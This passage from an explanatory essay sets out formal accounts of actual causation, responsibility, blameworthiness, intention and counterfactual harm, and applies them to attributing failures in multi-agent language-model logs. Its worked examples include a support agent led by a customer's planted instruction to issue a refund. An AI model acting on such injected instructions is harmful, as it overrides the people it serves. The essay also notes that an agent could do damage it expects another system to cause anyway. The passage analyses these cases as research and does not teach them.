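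Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that handles such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, X=x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a given model and for a given setting of the noise, if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X=x and φ both happened.
- AC2: There is an alternative value x′, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
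- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 requires that a cause have no unnecessary parts. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. AC2, the main condition, is the but-for test when W is empty. Freezing the variables in W at their actual values lets AC2 identify a cause even when a backup would have produced the same outcome.

For the bottle, let ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS whether it shatters:

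SH = ST

BH = BT·(1 − SH)

BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, and 0 otherwise

Both children throw, so ST = BT = 1. Suzy's rock hits (SH = 1), Billy's does not (BH = 0), and the bottle shatters. To test Suzy's throw, we put BH in W, which freezes it at 0, and set ST to 0. Then SH = 0 and BH = 0, so the bottle does not shatter, and Suzy's throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, we set BT to 0. Suzy's rock still hits, whichever other variables we freeze at their actual values, so the bottle shatters and Billy's throw is not a cause.

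The verdict depends on which variables the model contains. If it has only the two throws and the bottle, nothing in it distinguishes Suzy from Billy, so AC2 fails for each throw separately and the two throws together are the cause. An investigator therefore has to know something about the process that led to the outcome, such as whose rock arrived first. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several rival definitions, including one in which a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome.

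AC2 concerns what would have happened in this particular case, with its noise unchanged, so actual causation is a rung-three question. In the pill example, there is no variable to hold fixed between taking the pill and the outcome, so AC2 reduces to the but-for question, which no trial could settle. The bottle example is easier because we know the equations and saw whose rock hit.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

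Saying only whether an act caused an outcome is often too coarse. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare an election won 11–0 with one won 6–5. They define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

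In the 6–5 election, any one of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has degree of responsibility 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before a given voter could reverse the result, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. Degree of responsibility builds on the 2001 definition of causation, which allows such changes to other people's votes and counts all eleven votes as causes. The 2015 definition allows other votes to be held fixed only as they were actually cast, so no single vote caused the 11–0 result, although any six votes together did.

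Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if we may hold fixed that Billy's rock misses. But that means imagining that Billy throws with perfect aim and misses anyway, and Chockler and Halpern accept that one may want to exclude such settings as unreasonable. If we exclude them, we have to suppose that Billy does not throw. That counts as one change, so Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

The same number also measures fault tolerance in engineering. A component with degree of responsibility 1 for a system's success is a single point of failure, whereas a degree of 1/3 means the system can survive any two failures.

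Degree of responsibility assumes the facts are known. Degree of blame accounts for what the agent did not know by averaging the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. Chockler and Halpern also allow the average to use what the agent should have known. A doctor who never learned that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure has no blame for the harm it does to such a patient if judged by what he knew, but has a good deal if judged by the medical literature.

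Although this average is about future outcomes, calculating it still requires rung-three reasoning. For a doctor who prescribes the pill, the degree of responsibility for a death is 1 if the patient dies with the pill but would have lived without it, and 0 otherwise. The average is therefore h, the share of patients whom the pill harms, and h can't be determined from the trial.

### Blameworthy choices

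Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a different measure for choices. It starts from how much more likely an action a makes a bad outcome φ than an alternative a′ would:

δ = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′))).

They then reduce this number if the alternative would have been costly. With c(a) for the expected cost of an action, and N for a number larger than any of the costs, the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

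δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

The overall degree of blameworthiness is the largest value over all the alternatives. A larger N makes cost count for less.

Suppose Bob can save Tom's life only by giving up his own, and he does nothing. Tom's death is certain if Bob does nothing and impossible if he acts, so δ = 1. If the cost of Bob's death is 9 and N = 10, his blameworthiness is only 0.1. In another of their cases, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot help five of them, but it cuts the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. Not pulling it therefore has δ = 0 for the five deaths and δ = 0.8 for the sixth.

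Each probability in δ concerns a single action, so δ is interventional, and an agent can keep it low using only trial results. For the pill, δ = max(0, p₀ − p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the recovery rates without and with it. This is the lower bound on h from the previous section. If we ignore the costs of the actions, the doctor's blameworthiness is therefore the smallest degree of blame consistent with the trial.

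This rule is lenient. In model B the pill kills half of all patients and saves the other half, yet the doctor's blameworthiness for the deaths is 0. A stricter rule cannot simply use a different φ, because φ has to be an event in a single world, such as a patient dying. "A patient dies who would have lived without the pill" compares two worlds, so allowing it as φ would turn δ into a counterfactual quantity.

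The cost term is less straightforward, because in general it requires a rung-three comparison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the cost of a by taking the world as it would otherwise be, changing only the variables that represent costs to the values they would have under a, and measuring how much utility this loses. This combines one action's costs with the rest of a world in which the agent may have done something else. If the utility of the costs simply adds to the utility of everything else, and the costs have no further effects, the rest of the world cancels out. Then c(a′) − c(a) is the difference between the average costs of the two actions, which a trial can measure. This covers costs such as time or money that the agent values at a fixed rate. It fails if, say, an injury to the rescuer matters much more when the rescue has also failed.

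An agent with rung-two knowledge and a simple enough account of costs can therefore avoid choices that are blameworthy in this sense. An investigator who wants to know which act caused an injury needs rung-three knowledge. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe causality as purely retrospective and blameworthiness as purely prospective, and expect autonomous agents to focus on the prospective part. They cite research by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which people judged how wrong an act was largely by what the agent believed, but their views on punishment also depended on what it had caused.

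An agent can cause an outcome without being blameworthy for it. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. The poisoning is an actual cause of the death, for the same reason that Suzy's throw is. But if Black was certain to succeed, the poisoning made no difference to the probability of Smith's death, so Jones's blameworthiness is 0, even though he intended to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because nobody can be certain of such a backup in practice. Still, an agent trained only to keep its own blameworthiness low would have little reason to avoid doing damage that it expected another system to do anyway.

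When a group causes harm, the blameworthiness of its members can add up to much less than the blame the group seems to deserve. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's fishing example, each fisherman may justifiably believe that the others will take too many fish whatever he does, so each has low blameworthiness for the collapse of the stock. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as one agent, whose blameworthiness would be close to 1, and then using Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility and blame to help divide it. That division would again depend on counterfactuals.

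Blame also depends on whose probabilities the judge uses. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the distribution open, so that a judge can use what the driver should have believed. An AI agent could likewise be judged by its own estimates or by those of a competent developer. Using the agent's own estimates would allow poor calibration to excuse a bad choice.

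### Intention

An agent can be blameworthy for a side effect that it did not intend. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, an agent intended an *action* if it had at least one alternative and the action's expected utility was at least as high as that of every alternative. Applying this test requires only rung-two (interventional) reasoning.

Intending to affect an *outcome* is more demanding. Roughly, an agent that does a intends to affect O if some other action would be at least as good once O was guaranteed to turn out as it would under a. In one example, Louis bombs the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis cares only about an inheritance that Rufus stands in the way of, so he would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway. He therefore intends Rufus's death. He would still plant it if Sibella were going to die anyway, so he does not intend her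 death.

If Louis wants both of them dead, fixing either death alone leaves him a reason to plant the bomb. Under the full definition, he therefore intends to affect every outcome in a set if fixing them all would remove his reason to act and fixing any smaller set would not.

The definition also distinguishes two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, an agent diverts a runaway trolley away from five people onto a side track where one man is standing. The agent would have done the same if the man had not died, so his death is unintended. In the second, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the collision with the man stops the trolley, so the agent intends the collision. Whether the agent also intends his death depends on whether the model has separate variables for the collision and the death.

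To apply the definition, we have to evaluate a world in which the agent takes a different action a′ while O keeps the value it would have had under a. Suppose a doctor gives a drug that affects both the heart and the kidneys. To find out whether she intended to affect the heart, we need to know how much she would value withholding the drug if each patient's heart still did as well as it would have with the drug. If she values the organs separately and neither affects the other, the average results for each organ with and without the drug are enough. But if she cares about how many patients have both organs working, we need to combine each patient's heart outcome with the drug and the same patient's kidney outcome without it. That combination is a rung-three quantity, though the experiment described earlier, with a separate dose for each organ, could sample it.

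The probabilities here are the doctor's beliefs. An error in her model of the drug changes what she intended, so the investigator has to find out what the agent's model was, not only whether it was correct. An agent that has learned only from experiments may have no settled beliefs about how the outcomes under different actions are related. If so, some questions about its intentions may have no definite answer.

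### Which agent caused the failure?

Developers now regularly face the question of actual causation when a team of language models fails at a task and leaves a long log. Who&When, a dataset published in 2025, tests whether the responsible agent and step can be identified from the log. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, the dataset defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. This is a but-for test that selects the earliest step when several qualify.

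*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) puts the best early step-level accuracy of language models judging these logs at about 14%. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (DeepScientist, Weng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the low scores to a lack of counterfactual reasoning. Its method instructs a model to go through Pearl's abduction, action and prediction in a single response. The method's code page, ResearAI's *A2P*, reports step-level accuracy of 47.46%, 2.85 times the baseline.

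This is a large gain, but human experts labelled the failures by judgement, without rerunning the tasks. A high score therefore shows agreement with people's opinions about a counterfactual. Those opinions may be good, but nobody has checked them against what a corrected agent would do. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the same approach, but uses a model instead of experts to judge whether a minimal repair at each candidate step would have prevented the failure.

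Newer benchmarks control how the failure arises. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then injects one error. This produces 12,326 failed runs with a known error step. *AgenTracer* also uses replay and injected faults to create labels, then trains a small model on them. It reports that reasoning models generally scored below 10% accuracy, and that its own model beat much larger ones by up to 18.18% on Who&When. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides full execution traces of software and web tasks, with optional replay, and tests judges with and without the reference answer. *ReplayRCA* (2026) says that benchmark showed that fuller traces and reproducible environments improve attribution.

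Recent judges do better on at least some data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gave 311 failed runs to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which found the error step in at least 536 of 933 attempts. The recorded reasoning in these logs stopped at the error, which could have revealed the answer. But when the auditors filled the later gaps with a stock sentence, accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points, and only one of the 536 correct answers moved to the new stopping point, so the judges were not relying on that clue. The audit also includes cases where a simple classifier found the labelled error by scoring each step alone, without the task or the rest of the log. Some errors evidently look wrong in isolation, and a judge can find these without working out what would have happened otherwise.

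*ReplayRCA* does not use labels. It replays the run with the judge's proposed fix and gives credit if the fix works. The score is useful for repairs, but a fix that works need not address the earliest cause. For example, someone might save a bottle by catching Suzy's rock in mid-air, but that would not make their earlier inaction the cause of anything.

### Does a rerun answer the question?

Changing one step of a log and running it again directly tests the counterfactual if nothing in the run is random or hidden. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that a counterfactual question without hidden factors reduces to an interventional one, because there is nothing to infer from what happened.

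Most agents do involve chance. Suppose an agent makes a doubtful choice at step 3, and a payment service that it calls at step 5 fails half the time, regardless of what happened earlier. The run fails. A developer corrects step 3 and reruns the log, and the run succeeds. The correction may have done nothing, and the payment service may simply have worked this time. The developer could rerun the log many times with and without the correction. If the correction does nothing, both versions will succeed half the time. But this comparison is a randomised trial, and it would give the same result if the correction rescued half of the runs and ruined the other half, as in model B.

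Shah's method accepts this and works with distributions. It keeps the log up to some step, lets the agent decide again from there many times, and records how often the run still fails. Redoing an early, irrelevant step also redoes every later one, including the decision that mattered, so the early step appears to have an effect. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still changes the failure rate. In a demonstration, a customer's message tricks a support agent into issuing a refund, and the method identifies the decision to refund, not the tool call that carried it out.

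If a run fails only when steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, measuring each step's effect while holding the other wrong makes each look fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about twice the total. Shah instead uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each step's contribution over every combination of the other steps being held or redrawn. In a simulation with two such steps and a third irrelevant one, the method assigned them 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which add up to close to the correct total of 0.91. The method has so far been validated only in simulations like this, where the right answer is known in advance.

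To answer the question about one particular run, the developer also has to reproduce its random events, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, then restored each one and continued with a fixed policy, without a language model. The restored copies were identical to the saved states and always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers, and restoring it removed every discrepancy. The final grade was the same throughout, so a check on outcomes alone would have missed the problem.

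They propose that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should support the claim by actually running an intervention, or with an estimator tested against such interventions, and should report how faithfully the replay reproduces an unedited run. They also distinguish exact replay, which a claim about one run requires, from replay that only reproduces the right distribution of outcomes. This is essentially the difference between rung three and rung two. Exact replay may be unavailable for company-hosted models, because their outputs can vary even with sampling switched off. Shah found that a single local model with a fixed seed did replay exactly.

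The developer must also decide what else to change. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake. If the developer edits the log so that the mistake never appears but leaves the file missing, the rerun measures the effect of what the agent remembers, not the effect of the deletion. To undo both the memory and the deletion, the developer must restart from a point before the mistake.

### What a language model would have said

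Even with perfect records, a counterfactual about a language model can depend on how its software uses random numbers. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word, and a sampler uses random numbers to choose one. Many samplers choose words with the same probabilities but use the random numbers differently.

Suppose a support agent has to reply "approve", "escalate" or "refuse". A customer's message contains a planted instruction, which makes the probabilities of these replies 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Without the instruction, they would be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The agent replied "escalate". What would it have replied without the instruction?

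One common sampler draws a single number between 0 and 1, then adds up the words' probabilities in list order and outputs the word that takes the total past that number. If the order is approve, escalate, refuse, then "escalate" means the number was between 1/2 and 3/4, and any number in that range gives "refuse" under the other probabilities. But if the order is escalate, approve, refuse, then the number was below 1/4, and the other probabilities give "escalate" again.

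Another sampler uses the Gumbel-max method. It draws a separate random number for each word from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the word's probability, and picks the word with the highest total. Reusing these numbers means keeping each word's draw and changing only the probabilities. If pⱼ and qⱼ are the probabilities of word j with and without the instruction, the chance that word i wins both times is

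1 / (the total over all words j of max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ)).

For "escalate" this is 1/(2 + 1 + 2) = 1/5. Since "escalate" originally had a probability of 1/4, the agent would have escalated again with probability (1/5)/(1/4) = 80%. Otherwise it would have refused. It would never have approved, because under this method a different word can replace the word originally chosen only if its probability rises relative to that word's.

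| How the random numbers carry over | Approve | Escalate | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number; list runs approve, escalate, refuse | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One number; list runs escalate, approve, refuse | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gumbel-max, same draws | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| New random numbers | 25% | 25% | 50% |

No test of the agent's replies could distinguish these cases, because all four give the same output probabilities for each message. Someone with the code and the random numbers can work out what the actual system would have done, but the answer depends on the order of a word list, and it is hard to see why that should affect anyone's blame. Matching the random numbers is even harder for longer replies, because the texts diverge after the first different word. Shah leaves this as future work for the same reason.

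The last row of the table matches the independent potential outcomes that Beckers proposes for causally complete models, an approach he has applied to language models in separate work. On this view, a step gets a new draw if its inputs change and otherwise keeps its recorded result. If the payment service in the earlier example received the same request in either case, it would still have failed. A rerun that redraws only the affected steps would therefore give the right counterfactual probabilities.

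The view fits ordinary software less clearly, because most samplers get their numbers from a deterministic generator with a seed, and a model that includes every cause should include the seed. The answer then depends on the code again. For most audits, it is more useful to know that the planted instruction raised the chance of approval from 1/4 to 1/2, which anyone who can run the model can measure.

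## Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

People often define harm, like blame, by what would have happened otherwise. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Carlson (2018) sets out the standard wording: an act harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off.

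Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula that an AI system could use. It requires a structural causal model, a utility function U that scores how well off the person is, and a default action ā to compare with. Suppose the agent takes action a in context x, and outcome y follows. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = the total over every outcome y* of P(Y(ā)=y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)).

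The probability is computed with Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction. The max counts only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default, so cases in which she would have been worse off do not offset them. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. An agent can calculate the expected harm before acting by averaging h over the possible outcomes of action a. If only survival matters, the expected harm is P(Y(ā)=1, Y(a)=0), the share of patients who die under a but would have lived under the default.

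### Two treatments with the same survival rate

In Richens and colleagues' main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

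The causal model has three independent noise terms. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients survive on treatment 1 if they are robust or not resistant, and on treatment 2 if they are not allergic. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because no robust patient dies on it. Treatment 2 kills patients who are both robust and allergic, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

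A trial would show only the survival rates of 50%, 80% and 80%. By the bounds given earlier, the harm of either treatment could then be anything from 0 to 0.2. The harm of treatment 2 would be 0.2 if only robust patients had the allergy, and 0 if only the others had it. The trial could not rule out that treatment 1 is the more harmful of the two. Medical knowledge can narrow the range. For example, a post-mortem might show that a patient died of an allergic reaction to the treatment. But it would not show whether she would have survived the disease untreated, and the figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are unrelated.

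### Weighing harm against benefit

For any two numbers u and v, max(0, u − v) − max(0, v − u) = u − v. Applying this to each case and averaging gives Richens and colleagues' first theorem:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = expected benefit of a − expected harm of a.

Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both raise survival by 0.3, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Such an agent will accept any amount of extra harm if the benefit rises by the same amount.

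To give harm more weight, Richens and colleagues replace U with a harm-penalised utility,

V = U − λh,

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent then accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores 0.7 and no treatment scores 0.5.

Another of their examples compares harm aversion with ordinary caution about risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

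An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she loses $2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, never makes the clever trade, whatever the multiple. It rescales the investment or cancels it, because it counts the market's fluctuations against the trade even though they would have happened anyway. A harm-averse assistant makes the clever trade if its harm aversion is above 11.93. Below that, it also multiplies the investment by 20, so harm aversion alone does not make an agent cautious.

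The risk-averse assistant fails because it has no baseline, but it can get one without counterfactuals. If it penalised only variance beyond the default's, it would make the trade whenever its multiple was above about 0.0032, and it could get all the numbers it needs from trials of each option.

### An antipsychotic dose

Richens and colleagues also apply their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They take their model from Crippa and Orsini's *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (2016), which pooled five trials to estimate the average improvement in a symptom score at each daily dose. The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg. When the default is no drug and harm aversion is set to 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose would cut the expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the average effect.

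The percentages make this trade look better than it is. With the parameters that Richens and colleagues list, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. The lower dose gives up 0.2 points of improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm, which is worthwhile only for someone with a harm aversion of about 45 or more. Richens and colleagues do argue for a large harm aversion in medicine.

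The source of the harm figure is also a problem. In the model, the drug harms a patient if its effect on that patient is negative, and the spread of effects comes from the random effects in the meta-analysis. But *Antipsychotics for negative and positive symptoms of schizophrenia*, which uses the same statistical method, explains that these random effects account for differences between studies. They describe how the average effect varies from trial to trial, which may be very different from how the effect varies from patient to patient. The study demonstrates the method well, but its harm figure does not establish how many patients the drug harms.

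Richens and colleagues then change the model to show how a risk-averse rule can go wrong. They add a noise term that makes untreated patients vary widely and shrinks as the dose rises. They report that a rule penalising variance now picks a dose that is both less effective and more harmful than 19.3 mg. The more heavily the rule penalises variance, the closer its dose gets to 16.7 mg. Whether that dose is more harmful depends on how the new noise relates to the old. If the two are independent, as the paper's equation suggests, the expected harm is about 0.56 points at 16.7 mg and 0.87 at 19.3 mg, so the lower dose is less harmful. If a single noise term drives both kinds of variation, the figures are 0.14 and 0.10, so the lower dose is more harmful. Trials at every dose would give the same results under either assumption.

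### The argument that factual objectives fail

Richens and colleagues conclude from a more general argument that agents cannot reliably avoid harm without counterfactual reasoning. The argument concerns factual objectives, which average a fixed score J(a, x, y) of the context, the action and the outcome. Most rewards in machine learning have this form, including scores learned from human feedback. The argument has four premises:

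1. Harm is a comparison with what would have happened under a default action.
2. An agent should never take a *strictly harmful* action, meaning one for which some alternative has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm.
3. The person's utility depends on outcomes. For any two of the relevant actions, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other.
4. The way actions lead to outcomes may change. The agent may retrain afterwards, but it keeps the same objective.

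These premises imply that, for an agent maximising the person's own utility, some change of environment makes a strictly harmful action optimal (Theorem 3). Theorem 4 extends this to every factual objective, if premise 3 holds for the default and two other actions. For an agent that maximises harm-penalised utility, a strictly harmful action is never optimal (Theorem 2), because an alternative with at least as much utility and less harm would score higher.

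The proof of Theorem 4 generalises the pill example. It starts from an environment with a default action and two alternatives, all with the same expected utility, where each person's potential outcomes are independent. It then moves a little probability between the joint outcomes of the default and one alternative. This changes how many people that alternative harms, but not how often each outcome occurs under either action. The proof uses this to construct two environments, one where the first alternative is more harmful than the second and one where it is less harmful. A factual objective ranks the actions the same way in both environments, so in at least one it fails to rule out the more harmful action.

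Suppose that treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 20% of patients in environment P, and that the reverse is true in environment Q. In both environments, 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with either treatment. Any rule that uses only these survival rates, and that treats patients at all, will give some of them a needlessly harmful treatment in at least one environment.

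The condition that the rule "treats patients at all" matters because Theorem 4, as worded, is false if the default action is available. The default can never be strictly harmful, since its harm compared with itself is zero. An objective that scores 1 for the default and 0 for everything else is therefore factual and avoids strictly harmful actions in every environment. The proof doesn't cover this case because it never offers the agent the default on its own. It has the agent choose between the other two actions, or between one of them and a lottery over the other and the default. This objective would be no use for treating patients, and it does not refute the version with P and Q.

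The proofs also need exact ties in expected utility, because an agent that maximises expected utility can take a strictly harmful action only when another action is exactly as good. If treatment 1 saved one more patient in a million than treatment 2, choosing it would not be strictly harmful, however many people it harmed. Fixing a harm aversion makes this less of a problem for the argument. With λ = 1, avoiding a harm of 0.2 is worth far more than one extra survivor in a million, so a rule based on survival rates would still make a bad choice in one of the two environments.

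### What the harm-averse agent has to know

The harm-averse agent picks treatment 1 in P and treatment 2 in Q, so it has to know which environment it is in. It could not learn this from any trial of the three options. Records of what patients choose for themselves would not help either, because the argument assumes that no hidden factor affects both the choice and the outcome. A harm-averse agent that learned its causal model from experiments would therefore have the same evidence in both environments. If it started from the same assumptions in each, it would arrive at the same model, choose the same treatment and be wrong in one of them.

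So the harm-averse agent does better only because it is given the right causal model. The theorems compare an agent that has information about a change no experiment could reveal with an agent that lacks it. The factual agent's designers could also use this information if they had it. In a fixed environment, U − λh is a function of the context, action and outcome, so it could serve as the score J. Theorem 4 rules out a single score that works in every environment.

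That result is still useful when knowledge of mechanisms comes from a source other than trials. Suppose clinicians train an agent with feedback that penalises deaths on treatment 2, and researchers later discover that the allergy affects only patients who would have died anyway. The harm-averse agent can add this to its causal model and stop avoiding treatment 2, while the other agent has to wait for someone to revise its reward. But this supports the knowledge reading of the title question, because the agent needs information that separates P from Q, and a counterfactual objective does not supply it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume knowledge of the causal model, and they suggest using bounds when the model is unknown.

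### Capping the worst case

Trials can estimate the upper bound on harm described earlier. A rule based on this bound is not a factual objective in the theorem's sense, because a factual objective gives each outcome a fixed score, while the bound also depends on outcomes under the default. The proof still applies, since it only requires that the rule depend on nothing beyond the outcome distributions of separate actions. Both treatments have an upper bound of 0.2 in both P and Q, so the rule cannot distinguish the needlessly harmful treatment from the other.

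A cap on the upper bound can still guarantee that harm never exceeds a chosen limit. A limit of 25% allows both treatments, and neither exceeds it in either environment. If the limit is 10%, the rule forbids both, which is safe by this standard but leads to 30 more deaths in every hundred patients than treatment would, even though one of the treatments harms nobody.

Richens and colleagues suggest penalizing the upper bound on harm instead of the harm itself. This guarantees that the agent never departs from the default at a worse ratio of benefit to harm than it is meant to accept. With λ = 2, each treatment scores 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, below the 0.5 for no treatment, so the agent withholds both. An agent that knew the original causal model would score treatment 1 at 0.8 and use it. Here the extra knowledge makes the agent more useful but no safer, since the agent without it was already avoiding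 harm.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies such a limit to systems that narrow down the options from which a human chooses. Its method controls the harm directly under a strong monotonicity assumption about individual cases. Under a weaker, interventional assumption, it controls an upper bound on the harm, so it may reject some settings that would have been acceptable. Other researchers replace the target with one that trials can measure, such as the "interventionist" definition that *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) discusses or the additive losses of *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025).

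### Choosing the default action

All of these figures depend on the default. In Richens and colleagues' model of the two treatments, the expected harms are as follows.

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

Doing nothing is harmless in the first column and the most harmful option in the other two. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and treat the choice as part of the question. If a passer-by with no duty of care fails to treat a patient, the natural default is no treatment, so the passer-by has not harmed anyone. If a doctor withholds treatment 1 when the guidelines require it, the natural default is treatment 1, and there is a 60% chance that a patient who died would have survived with it. If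 the guidelines recommend treatment 2 and the patient dies of the allergy, Richens and colleagues again compare with no treatment, because the question is now what the drug did to her.

This flexibility fits the way people talk about harm, but an agent needs its default set in advance, and whoever sets it can decide much of what counts as harm. For example, a company that made its current product the default could keep injuring customers at the same rate and report no harm.

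Some definitions avoid naming a default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action with any alternative that does worse on average, and counts the people for whom that alternative would have been better. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme proposes that the relevant alternatives depend on the question the situation raises. Other definitions, such as the one in *What it means for an event to harm*, use the past as the baseline. *Owner-Harm* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. Under its definition, an agent harms its owner if the owner ends up worse off than at the start and one of the agent's actions caused the change. Setting this baseline doesn't require imagining what would have happened under another action, although deciding whether the agent's action caused the change may. But an agent that sacrificed some files to stop a break-in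 already under way could count as harming its owner, even if doing nothing would have lost everything.

Methods for limiting side effects have run into similar problems. They penalise an agent for changing its environment more than its task requires, so they also need a baseline. One option is the starting state, but according to *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), this can penalise changes that the agent did not cause. A second option is the state that would now exist if the agent had never acted. A third, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so inaction never incurs a penalty.

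*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that a poor baseline can give an agent a reason to interfere with events around it or to undo its own useful effects. Inaction can also be a dangerous baseline. If a driverless car would crash by doing nothing, a penalty measured against inaction will not discourage it from crashing. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to find a general way to define such baselines.

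These penalties do not always require rung-three knowledge. One method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. It compares the expected values of acting and not acting, and experiments can estimate each separately. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting the penalty's strength as the agent runs, with guarantees on how often the agent violates its limits. But small average changes do not rule out harm to individuals, as model B of the pill shows.

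### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm using actual causation. They replace the default action with a default utility d, which depends on the situation. An act harms a person if:

- H1: the person's utility is below d;
- H2: the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

For *strict* harm they add H3, that the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off.

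The definition handles preemption. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Bob would have lost them anyway, so the simple comparative account implies that Alice did not harm him. Under H2, we can hold fixed that Eve stole nothing, as with Billy's rock in the bottle example, and Alice's theft then counts as harm. The default utility also separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman decides not to give Robin golf clubs, Robin is no worse off than he was entitled to expect, so H1 fails.

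Their main example is a driverless car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob, less severely than the collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If the model includes alerting Bob as an option, and he would in fact have steered clear, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the dispute is about which options the car had, but it does not settle who is right.

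Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues' approach makes the default action harmless by definition, though a doctor who follows the guidelines may still harm a patient with a rare reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and that the modeller can choose another, as they do for the allergic patient. They can also get the intuitive answer about Alice and Eve by excluding the theft's effect on Eve from the comparison. Beckers and colleagues are uneasy about this because it lets the modeller choose which effects count without a principled basis.

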